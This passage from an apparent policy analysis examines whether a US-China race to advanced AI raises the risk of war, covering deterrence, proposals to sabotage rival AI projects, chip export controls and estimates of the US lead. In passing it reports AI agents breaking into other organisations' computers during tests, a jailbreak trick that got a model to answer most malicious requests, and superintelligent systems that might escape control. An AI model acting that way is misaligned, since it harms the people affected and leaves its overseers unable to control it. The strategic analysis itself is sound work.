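| Slight decline, cheap war | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.505 | Wait |

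When the decline is sudden and war does little damage, the rising state can't secure peace even by giving up everything it has now, because its rival expects to get nothing later. Nuclear weapons matter because they make war so destructive. With these numbers, attacking is no longer worthwhile once *c* reaches 0.5, and above 0.9 even certain victory isn't worth fighting for. A country could easily lose more in a nuclear war than whatever it was fighting over was worth, which would put *c* above 1.

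The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. If the same fall from 0.6 to 0.1 comes in ten equal steps, the declining state never gains by attacking, even when war would do little damage, because at each step the rising state can offer it enough to make waiting better. The idea of an intelligence explosion is dangerous for peace because states that believe it expect power to shift in one large step.

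A state can have reason to attack even if it is unsure that the shift is coming. Suppose it thinks a rival's AI project may cause the sudden decline, and that its position will otherwise stay the same. If war costs 0.1, attacking is worthwhile once the chance of decline exceeds about 11 per cent. If war costs 0.45, the threshold is about 63 per cent. Leaders therefore need high confidence in their forecasts before starting a very costly war, and forecasts about AI rarely justify that confidence.

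Some attacks on an AI project would fall short of war. A state that tampers with a rival's software loses little unless the conflict escalates, so nuclear weapons may deter an invasion without deterring sabotage.

### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

Deterrence between nuclear powers depends on both having a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry that AI could take away this capability. AI might find submarines and mobile launchers by combining faint traces from many sensors. It might also break into the systems that pass on launch orders, or make missile defences good enough to stop the few weapons that survived a first strike.

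Fearon gives the fullest reply, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, launchers on lorries, bombers in the air and buried stocks of warheads at about the same moment. If it had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 12 submarines, and these chances were independent, its chance of destroying all 12 would be only 54 per cent. Even with a 99 per cent chance against each, the risk that at least one survived would be one in nine. The attacker also couldn't rehearse, so it would have no good way to check its estimate. Edward Geist of RAND, whose 2023 book Fearon cites, thinks combining the sensor data may be too hard for any computer.

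Fearon also expects a threatened state to respond. It could deploy decoys, isolate its nuclear controls more thoroughly from outside networks, and send submarines into lakes where enemy forces couldn't follow. If missile defence became nearly perfect, it could smuggle warheads into the other country. Russia has already developed a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

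If Fearon is right, even a huge economic lead from AGI would not let one nuclear power conquer another. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous. Nuclear powers can still confront each other over places such as Taiwan. Fearon compares these crises to auctions, in which the side willing to run the greater risk may win even if it is weaker.

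The submarine calculation assumes that an attacker would have to defeat each submarine separately. If all 12 shared a weakness, such as a flaw in the radio system used to reach them, the calculation would be far too optimistic. Fearon thinks an attack on communications would have only temporary effects, but a temporary failure might last long enough for missiles to arrive. His countermeasures also take time to build, and he accepts that trying to restore a threatened deterrent could itself be dangerous.

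It is harder to judge how far Fearon's argument applies to superintelligence. He rules out highly effective mind control and admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash generals. Rendall and colleagues quote two scholars who think an artificial superintelligence would have powers traditionally ascribed to gods, and they suggest that speculating about its effect on deterrence may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. This possibility is a good reason to be less certain of Fearon's conclusion, but it does not show specifically how an AI could find a submarine. For AI that people can currently describe, Fearon has the better case.

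Governments may be frightened anyway. Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than what it can do. Beijing has more reason to worry than Washington because an attacker would have fewer weapons to find in a first strike on China. In 2025 outside experts estimated China's stockpile at about 600 warheads and America's at about 3,700.

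### Shorter decisions

A state that expects a first strike may try to make its retaliation faster or automatic. The Soviet Union built a system, often called the "dead hand", that could help send launch orders if nuclear explosions had cut off the country's leaders. Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. It would protect them against a surprise attack, but also remove people who might notice a mistake.

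In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few, and he reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. An AI system might have reached the same conclusion as Petrov, and it would not have been tired or afraid. But it might instead have relied on the pattern in its data, as the satellites' software did, and an enemy might learn to feed it misleading patterns. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, and Donald Trump and Xi have since reached an understanding on military decisions.

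Automation can speed up conventional fighting too. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, describes a "flash war", by analogy with the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacted to each other faster than people could follow. Two navies' automated defences might escalate in a similar way, each treating the other's response as a new attack. Mueller considers it well established that wars don't start by accident. The historical record supports him, but leaders in every past crisis had some time to think, and Brundage worries that automation could take that time away.

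AI may also make it harder for states to judge who would win a war. Rendall and colleagues point out that a country might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already disabled some of its weapons, so both sides might expect to win. Fearon is more hopeful, because a general who can't trust his own equipment may be less willing to start a war. But generals would be cautious for this reason only if they suspected a problem, and a well-hidden attack would give them no reason to.

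### Taiwan's chip plants

Taiwan's chip plants could affect the chance of war in opposite directions.

Taiwan's chip plants may deter a Chinese attack because so many countries, including China, depend on them. Fighting would probably stop production even if no bomb hit a plant, since the plants need foreign machines, materials and engineers. But American export controls weaken this deterrent by reducing how much China would lose. A Chinese company that can't legally buy Taiwan's best chips has less reason to care whether they are still made.

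A Chinese government that expected to lose the race might even want Taiwan's chip production to stop. Both countries would suffer, but the United States relies more heavily on Taiwan's most advanced chips, so the gap between them might narrow. Stopping production would help China little if the United States were very close to AGI, because American data centres could keep using the chips they already had. It would help more in a race that lasted for years, though American plants would then have time to replace some of the lost supply. Taiwan's TSMC already makes advanced chips in Arizona.

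AI could also help an attacker during a war. Fearon suggests that better targeting might let China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan. He notes that Chinese missiles already threaten those forces, and that dispersing and hiding the forces would help protect them with or without AI. If a war over Taiwan began for reasons unrelated to the AI race, either side might still attack the other's data centres to weaken it.

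### Preventive attacks on AI projects

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A pre-emptive attack is a response to an attack that seems about to happen, and international law is more likely to allow it. A country that bombs a rival's data centre because it expects to be weaker in two years is making a preventive attack.

Mueller's list of possible targets for such an attack includes chip factories, power lines, the models themselves and the people who build them. The means range from missiles to assassination and software tampering so subtle that the victim blames its own engineers. The more limited methods are easier to deny, so threats of retaliation may not deter them, but they also tend to do less damage.

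Governments have often considered preventive attacks on nuclear programmes but only sometimes carried them out. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union before it tested a bomb in 1949. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered striking China's nuclear sites and raised the subject with Moscow, but no attack followed, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. None of these three targets had nuclear weapons. The record suggests that states attack such programmes mainly when the target can't retaliate very hard, which is somewhat reassuring for a contest between the United States and China, since each could retaliate heavily.

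Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash assessed the danger for AI in a 2025 RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Rendall and colleagues cite it to support their view that neither power is likely to go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Mueller cites it on the less familiar danger that the leader might attack too, since a country that already had AGI might want to stop others from getting it. This fits the calculation above, in which only the declining state has a reason to fight, because a leader that expects its lead to shrink is also a declining state.

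Rendall and colleagues add that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. This disbelief would make them careless about losing control of AI but also less likely to fight over it. They expect the danger to rise sharply if one country's leading systems were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. They think a government might then risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

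China might also choose to follow closely instead of attacking. Mueller suggests that its leaders could let American companies reach AGI first, steal what they could and then put it to better use. Sabotage would undermine this plan by damaging the research that China hoped to copy. China may also wait because its leaders doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. An American state project would remove that reason for waiting.

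### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some people think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, states don't try to gain a monopoly on superintelligence because they expect their rivals to wreck the project before it succeeds.

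A rival could escalate in steps, starting with spying and then covert sabotage, such as bribing an insider to tamper with training. It could then move to open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, then missile strikes on the building, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to spell out these steps in advance so that nobody mistakes one for another. They also want large data centres built far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

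Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, break the argument into four premises:

1. The first state to build superintelligence will be able to dominate all others.
2. A rival would rather risk war than be dominated.
3. The leader would rather limit its AI development than fight.
4. If both sides know this, they can settle into a lasting peace with limited AI development.

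Like other sceptics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney think that gradual progress or surviving nuclear arsenals could prevent domination. They add that a rival might steal the finished model. A commenter defending MAIM replied under their article that the gap in abilities is what matters, and that an intelligence explosion could make it enormous. The commenter counts theft as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap. This is a fair answer, but it makes MAIM depend on an intelligence explosion, since a rival has much less reason to attack if progress stays gradual.

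Leaders would also have to recognise the danger in time and be very confident about it before they would risk war. Most governments regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. The United States said in 2018 that it might answer some very damaging non-nuclear attacks with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, in which case their threat of sabotage would not be believable.

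The leader might not give way either. The United States could harden its data centres, hide its progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules. A president who slowed down because China threatened American companies would also appear to be giving in to blackmail.

Their last objection is that sabotage lacks most of what makes nuclear deterrence stable:

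| What helps deterrence | With nuclear weapons | With sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| A clear signal for action | The launch of a missile | Progress comes in small steps |
| Warning | Satellites and radar can see missiles coming | Outsiders may not see a project or know what its systems can do |
| Knowing whom to blame | Usually easy | Hackers can disguise themselves |
| An effective response | Very likely | Companies can rebuild or move their data centres |
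| Control of the weapon | A warhead does nothing until somebody launches it | An AI system might escape control |
| Shared understanding | Decades of practice | Very little |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier AI development, published David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* in 2025. Abecassis argues that deterrence needs a red line that a state must cross to get what it wants, and that others can see it cross. Hendrycks has proposed one such line, a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research without people. But a company could hand over its research to AI one task at a time, and no single month's change would justify an attack. By the time the whole fleet was running, other states might have very little time to respond.

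The proposal is also partly circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that threats of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. But MIRI objects that a state needs inspections to detect a violation, and can't credibly threaten to punish one it can't detect. The state could instead threaten other targets, such as power stations or satellites, until the other side let inspectors in. That would be an unprecedented kind of coercion, and any inspections that resulted would need careful checking.

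Sabotage may also achieve too little. Developers track a model's performance during training and keep saved copies, so they could notice tampering and restore an earlier version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Abecassis concludes that attacks on AI projects would probably cause delays, which might not deter a government that expected either to dominate the world or to be dominated. A rival would then also have to threaten much more destructive attacks on other targets.

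*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a 2025 RAND commentary by Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr, was an early critique, and Wildeford and Delaney build on it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller repeats its argument that a state losing the race may gladly accept retaliation in kind, because its rival has more to lose. If China wrecks the best American data centre and America wrecks the best Chinese one, China may gain more than it loses. Deterring the laggard would therefore require threatening something other than its AI.

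MAIM also does nothing about research that needs no giant data centre. *Against racing to AGI* notes that AI improves partly through better algorithms and better chips, and questions whether sabotage could stop either. It also warns that if developers became good at resisting hackers and saboteurs, only missiles would be left to enforce MAIM, and a rival would have to choose between doing nothing and bombing a nuclear power. For this reason, some supporters of MAIM would prefer that states leave their AI projects somewhat vulnerable. That conflicts with the case for protecting models from theft, and few companies would welcome it.

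A co-author of the proposal replied under Wildeford and Delaney's article that a fully automated research effort would probably take months, leaving time to notice and disrupt it. Governments could also adjust their red lines as they learned more and explain them through official and unofficial talks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue more broadly, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, that no great power would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent superiority, so threats of sabotage are likely whether or not anyone recommends them. Governments can make those threats less dangerous by preparing for them.

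This is the strongest argument for taking MAIM seriously, but it changes the claim from stable deterrence to a forecast. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, reads the original paper as predicting that countries will use force to stop rivals from racing to superintelligence. That prediction could be right even if the result is unstable, since states might attack each other's projects repeatedly, misjudge what the other side would tolerate and end up at war. Abecassis asks why neither power has yet gone beyond export controls to threats or sabotage against the other's AI. One plausible answer is that neither government yet believes superintelligence is close enough, or decisive enough, to be worth the risk. If so, MAIM would begin to work only once they did believe this, when a mistake would also be most dangerous.

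### What games and past arms races suggest

No one has observed a great power about to lose a race to AGI, but people have simulated the situation in role-playing games. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* reports on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024 for a total of almost 200 hours. Teams played the American and Chinese governments and developers such as Google, Microsoft and Baidu. The facilitators noticed that players in later games arrived knowing more about AI risks.

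In the games, the teams usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc. They spied constantly, and stealing models or research secrets was one of the most common moves. The race often ended with the losing bloc using military force to stop the winner from deploying its most powerful AI. Earlier uses of force mostly concerned Taiwan. Cutting off chips slowed AI development but didn't stop it, and made the situation less stable. Teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, contrary to the idea that one winner takes everything.

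The facilitators came away much more worried about a war between the two countries. But these findings are the recollections of three people who ran the games. An independent interviewer collected them, and the three then wrote them up themselves. One purpose of the game is to teach players about catastrophic risks from AI, so the rules probably make such risks prominent. Players also face no real danger if they start a war, and a team about to lose has little reason to save its forces for later. The games show that intelligent people can quickly talk themselves into an attack, but we can't infer from them how often real leaders would do so.

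Abecassis describes a somewhat different pattern in exercises of this kind, in which the two governments often sabotage each other covertly and development continues more slowly. He has not yet seen spying, hacking or even missile strikes stop it. If this pattern is realistic, sabotage could be common yet neither keep the peace nor start a large war.

Historical statistics cover real wars, but none of those wars were fought over AI. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace published a study of 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965, which seemed to provide overwhelming evidence that arms races lead to war. Of the 28 disputes that occurred during an arms race, 23 led to war, compared with only 3 of the other 71.

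Critics soon pointed out problems, including that Wallace had counted each pair of enemies in the two world wars separately, so a few large wars supplied most of his cases. In a 1983 study, Paul Diehl combined the linked disputes and used a different measure of military build-up. He found that a quarter of the disputes with a mutual build-up led to war, compared with roughly one in seven of the others, and that no arms race preceded 10 of his 13 wars. Later work by Susan Sample found a clear link between arms races and war before the Second World War but little sign of one afterwards. In 2005 Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison identified arms races between rivals without first looking for disputes, and again found that they made war more likely.

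Even the studies that find a link can't easily show what causes it. States that expect a war build weapons for it, so the danger of war may cause the build-up, rather than the build-up causing the danger. The change after 1945 fits the idea that nuclear weapons make war too destructive, but major powers have fought few wars with each other since then, so there is little to compare. Also, unlike the battleships and army budgets in these studies, most AI serves civilian purposes. The statistics therefore give some reason to worry about a race but no reliable estimate of how much it raises the risk of war.

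### Whether speed makes a race safer or more dangerous

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues that reaching AGI sooner might reduce the danger, in her chapter of the collection she wrote with colleagues. She thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because nobody knows what rivals can do or how they would react. The longer it lasts, the more chances there are for a fatal misjudgement. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

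Kreps also expects AGI itself to help, because a president considering a blockade could use it to estimate how the other side would interpret the move and how it might respond. If rival governments ran similar simulations and got similar answers, they would be less likely to surprise each other. She admits that such systems could reproduce their builders' mistakes, or mislead leaders who trusted them too much.

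Brundage thinks speed is a danger in itself. Washington and Moscow had years to develop the practices of nuclear deterrence, helped by diplomacy and meetings between their armed forces. With AI, he argues, the balance of power could change within weeks or months. Governments would have to decide about war before they understood what had happened, and their first attempt at a hotline or a shared rule might come too late. He predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, so the fast development she recommends might still be slower than the pace Brundage fears.

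They also make different assumptions about openness. Kreps assumes that governments can observe enough about each other's progress, for instance from test results and the size of data centres, to keep their expectations realistic. She concedes that openness creates a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. A race makes hiding more tempting. If states moved faster but hid their progress, the uncertain period would be shorter but the uncertainty would be worse.

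The commitment problem is also a reason not to move fast, since a sudden shift in power is harder to bargain over than a gradual one. Kreps is right that a long period of confusion gives leaders more opportunities to blunder, but a state that knows its rival will soon dominate it has a better reason to attack than a confused one. Openness would make war less likely if it revealed that neither side was about to pull far ahead, but it could start the war Kreps hopes to avoid if it revealed that one side was.

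## Whether a long lead makes a race safer

Many people who think a race would be dangerous conclude that the United States should try to win it by a wide margin. A close race gives both sides a reason to take risks, whereas a country far enough ahead can stop to fix a problem and still finish first. Armstrong's model supports this argument, since its leader takes fewer risks as the gap in capability grows. But the model takes the gap as given and leaves out how the leader got ahead and how its rival might respond. The case for seeking a long lead depends on four premises.

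1. The leader is the more careful side.
2. It can lengthen its lead, by denying its rival chips and by guarding its own secrets.
3. It will spend the lead on safety.
4. The laggard will not respond by taking more risks or by using force.

### Who makes the case

As Rendall and colleagues recount, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States should compete hard so that it could "cash in" part of its lead, if necessary, on extra safety work during an intelligence explosion. It would then use its strong position to oversee an international safety regime. Even a short lead could be valuable during such an explosion, because if AI made research ten times as fast, six months would contain as much progress as five years at the old pace.

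Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asks companies to slow down now. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He also wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. To preserve that lead, he asks Washington to withhold advanced chips from China, prevent smuggling and keep Chinese companies from copying American models.

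His company, Anthropic, had already made the part of this argument about competition in May. *2028* (2026) proposes a lead of 12 to 24 months and warns that a neck-and-neck race would pressure companies to release models without prudent testing. Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check its evidence.

American officials have agreed more on wanting a lead than on what it is for. Joe Biden's officials wanted as large a lead as possible, and they also asked companies for safety test results. Donald Trump wants to stay ahead too, but he treats the lead as a reason not to slow down. A long lead is supposed to make a race safer by giving the leader room to slow down, and he has not promised to use it that way.

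### Whether the leader is more careful

The evidence that American developers are more careful comes mostly from tests of misuse. Anthropic reports that in 2025 only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results, and none had published tests of whether their models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When CAISI, the US government's testing centre, gave a DeepSeek model openly malicious requests combined with a common trick for getting round safeguards, the model complied with 94 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Chinese companies also release many capable models for anyone to download, and users can then remove the safeguards.

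That is a large difference, but it concerns help for criminals. The best-known cases of AI agents breaking into other organisations' computers during tests involved American companies' agents. Those companies may have had more capable agents or disclosed more, and a Chinese developer with the same agents might have had worse accidents. Still, the record doesn't show which country would be better at keeping control of a superintelligence.

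The government's attitude to safety also matters, particularly if it takes over AI development. Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would do what people intend. They point out that job cuts in early 2025 targeted most of the federal employees who worked on AI, including on its safety. The government needs to be careful in the year its country builds the dangerous system, but nobody knows who will be president then, or whether that president will be more or less careful.

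Supporters of a lead often combine this claim about care with a claim about values. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both fear that an authoritarian state would use advanced AI for lasting repression. That is a serious reason to prefer an American victory to a Chinese one, but a democracy would not necessarily be more cautious than a dictatorship, and the builders' values would matter little if nobody could control the system.

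### How long the lead is

Most estimates put Chinese models several months behind American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of about seven months behind the American frontier, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. The article suggests adding about two months, because Epoch goes by release dates and American companies often delay releasing their best models. In May 2026, Epoch put openly available models about four months behind the frontier. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

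ChinaTalk also describes an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that starts from computing power. The top American developers have about 16 times as much as the top Chinese ones, and past experience suggests that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese companies then make up about half of that lead through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one.

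| Measure | Estimated lag | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch, Chinese models | About 7 months on average | Models that companies have not released |
| Epoch, openly available models | About 4 months | The best closed Chinese models |
| UK AI Security Institute, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months | Every other ability |
| Institute for Progress, computing power without distillation | About 13 months | Any difference in researchers' skill |

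These figures don't measure military power or how widely each country uses AI. A country with slightly worse models could gain more from them by using them in more of its factories. The figures also compare companies, so they would not include a secret state project. Most importantly, they measure what models can do, not how well their developers can control them, so the United States could be seven months ahead in building powerful systems without being ahead in making them safe.

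The American advantage in computing power is sixteenfold, or four doublings, and by the estimate from computing power, each doubling adds roughly three months or a little more to the lead. At that rate, a 12-month lead requires an advantage of about 13 times, which the United States already has, and a 24-month lead requires about 170 times. Stopping Chinese companies from copying American models might therefore be enough to reach the lower end of Anthropic's range. Reaching the upper end would take a far larger advantage in chips, unless AI systems greatly speed up the work of whoever is ahead.

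### Whether export controls lengthen it

Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor in the gap that the United States could control. There is good evidence that a shortage of advanced chips holds Chinese developers back. Anthropic notes that executives at leading Chinese AI companies say so themselves, and one at a large cloud company called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Anthropic also cites an analysis of company plans, which projects that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

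NDTV reports that China has kept narrowing the gap in models despite US chip export controls. Beijing has also avoided Nvidia's H200 chips, which Trump was willing to sell, to develop its own industry. It is giving up better chips now in return for independence later, as critics of the controls expected.

Neither side can prove its case from these facts. The gap might have closed faster if China had been able to buy any chip it wanted. China was also trying to make its own chips years before the controls, through its Made in China 2025 strategy and its national chip fund. The controls probably made that effort more urgent, and they gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

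The controls may therefore lengthen the lead for some years and shorten it later. If decisive AI systems arrive before 2030, the United States will probably have gained time when it mattered most. If they take another 15 years, China may by then have a complete chip industry that American rules can't restrict. So the case for controls as a way to gain time for safety depends on these systems arriving early.

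The export controls on chips also have gaps. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which the controls did not then cover. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, needs fewer chips. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic accused Alibaba in September of a distillation campaign involving 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures cut the data available to copiers by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects attackers to find ways round them.

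Theft could erase a lead much faster, because a spy who copies a finished model gets everything at once. *Against racing to AGI* describes a widely used scale with five levels of security. The highest would stop a determined attack by a powerful state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and they could not reach level four or five within a few months. Aschenbrenner's plan needs that protection before the intelligence explosion starts, so the work would have to begin well in advance.

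### Whether the leader would spend it

The Manhattan Project is the strongest counterexample to the idea that a leader will slow down. The United States began the project because it feared a German bomb. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg, and its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of one soon. The Americans were years ahead. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos the next month because he no longer had a reason to work on the bomb, and he seems to have been the only scientist who did. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, later testified that its staff never worked harder to speed up the bomb than after Germany surrendered.

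By then the project had other reasons to hurry. The war against Japan was still killing people every day, and Harry Truman wanted a test result in time for his meeting with Stalin at Potsdam. The army had also spent about $2 billion and would have to account for it. The case shows how easily governments can find new reasons to hurry when the original rival turns out not to be racing. Some of these reasons were good, though, so it doesn't show that governments never slow down.

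Some of the wartime haste at Los Alamos continued after the war, even though the American monopoly on the bomb gave scientists there plenty of time to be careful. In May 1946, the physicist Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold a metal shell slightly open around a plutonium core when the screwdriver slipped. The radiation killed him nine days later. An accident with the same core had killed his colleague Harry Daghlian the year before, but Los Alamos stopped doing such experiments by hand only after Slotin's death.

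A government that was ahead in AI would also have reasons to hurry, including economic growth, new medicines and the next election. The companies' pauses in 2026 show that developers will sometimes give up time for safety, but anyone who wants the largest possible lead will regret every month spent this way. Amodei hopes to avoid this trade-off by coordinating American companies while Washington slows China down, so that the United States can take more time and keep its lead. The plan is coherent, but it depends on the US government wanting both the extra time and the lead.

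*Against racing to AGI* explains how a lead could be used for safety, drawing on a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In this model, developers are safe as long as their most capable system stays within the range of capability they know how to control. Safety research widens that range, and tests show developers when they are about to leave it. But the tests help only if developers can then stop, and a government that has promised to win will find stopping difficult, however good its tests are.

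Racing also reduces what researchers can learn from each generation of systems. If development goes twice as fast, they have half as long to study each level of capability. Supporters of speed reply that safety researchers need advanced models, both to study and to help with the research. They do, and that is a good reason to build such models, but it is also a reason to spend longer on each before building the next.

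Most safety measures don't need a long lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would set the United States back perhaps 1 or 2 per cent in the race, while its advantage in computing power is tenfold. If that means losing 2 per cent of its computing power, the delay would be about three days by the rule above. The estimate may be too low, but a setback ten times larger would still leave most of the lead intact. A lead matters much more if developers find a problem that takes many months to solve.

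### The Manhattan trap

Even a careful leader with good security would have to worry that its rival might attack. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions that make winning attractive also make racing self-defeating. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. If both assumptions hold, a rival would see the leader's project as a threat to its existence, which is the usual motive for a preventive attack.

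Under the same assumptions, a loss of control would be both worse and more likely. A system that could defeat every other country's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. The system would probably give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very suddenly, which would leave its builders little time to check whether the methods that controlled the previous system still worked.

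Katzke and Futerman then present the leader with a dilemma. If spies can steal its work, the rival keeps up and the lead disappears. If they can't, the rival may have to choose between attacking and accepting defeat. The leader could escape this dilemma in three situations, and each has a problem:

| How the leader might avoid an attack | Why this is little help |
|---|---|
| The rival doesn't realise what superintelligence could do | Then the rival isn't racing, and the leader has no need to |
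| The leader hides its progress | The project would need huge data centres, a great deal of power and many staff |
| The rival expects to win | Then the race is close, and the leader has no time to spare for safety |

Better security and a longer lead can therefore make an attack more likely. *Against racing to AGI* gives another reason why the length of the lead matters. If AI advanced through numbered levels, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A short lead might then give the leader too little power to frighten anyone into war, while a long one would give it both time for safety and the ability to dominate. The laggard can't tell whether the leader intends to use its lead for safety or for domination.

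The argument shows only that a rival would have a motive to attack, and the threat of nuclear retaliation is a strong reason not to. It also applies only to people who believe in a decisive advantage. Anthropic says that the contest has no finish line, and the United States could want better AI than China's for ordinary economic and defensive reasons. Katzke and Futerman agree that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. But Beijing may not be able to tell the two apart. Anthropic proposes that the United States hold a growing lead and be able to deter aggression and extract cooperation, which would look to Beijing much like an attempt at domination.

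Amodei's essay combined a call for caution with a request to cut off China's chips, and Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). This is limited evidence, since Chinese officials would probably have objected to the chip controls whatever came with them, but it suggests that a leader can't easily ask a rival to help make AI safe while trying to put it further behind. Anthropic, by contrast, expects China to be more willing to engage on safety when the United States has a large advantage. A weaker state may have to make concessions, but in the models of Stafford and colleagues, a hostile one may gamble on an unsafe system instead.

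### If only one side slows down

The strongest reply to all this is that if the United States holds back and China doesn't, the first superintelligence may belong to a government that is less careful and answers to nobody. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond that no rival is certain to race, and that a state that races makes its rival more likely to race too. They take no position on whether a state should race if it is certain that its rival will do so no matter what.

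Their argument depends heavily on this reply, as their own payoffs show. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because a decisive advantage is doubtful. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but a state still never does worse by racing. If its rival holds back, it gets 3 whether or not it races, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

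Restraint becomes better only once the state's choice affects its rival's. Suppose the rival will race with probability *q* if the state holds back and with a higher probability *r* if the state races. Holding back is then worth 3(1 − *q*), and racing is worth 3(1 − *r*) + *r*, or 3 − 2*r*. Holding back is better when *q* is less than two-thirds of *r*. If racing would make the rival certain to race, the state should hold back if doing so would lower that probability below two-thirds. If China would race with a probability of 90 per cent if the state races and 80 per cent if it holds back, the state should race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on their exact numbers and suggest that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory, which would favour restraint. But the calculation shows why evidence on Beijing's intentions matters so much.

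The reply also depends on China keeping its pace if the United States slowed down. ChinaTalk questions this, because Chinese companies advance partly by following American ones. They distill American models, copy methods that others have shown to work, and buy training materials that have become cheaper. Without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind instead of six or seven. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would start learning from it six months later, and the gap between the two might hardly change.

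Limits on computing power would reduce the lead more, though perhaps less than people fear. By the rule above, American companies would lose about three months if they gave up half their computing power. The article concludes that the United States could probably regulate alone without losing its lead.

This is one analyst's estimate, and nobody knows exactly how much Chinese companies gain from following. Holding back releases would also do little to prevent theft or accidents inside the companies, where developers would keep building and using more powerful systems. If the United States stopped completely for several years, China could reach the American frontier and then pass it, though it would probably move more slowly once it had nobody ahead to copy.

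## Agreements to stop or slow, and how they could be checked

The main danger of stopping alone is that the other country could overtake the one that stopped. A moratorium that both countries kept would avoid this, but both governments would have to want one, and each would need a good way to verify that the other was complying.

### When a pause serves a state's own interest

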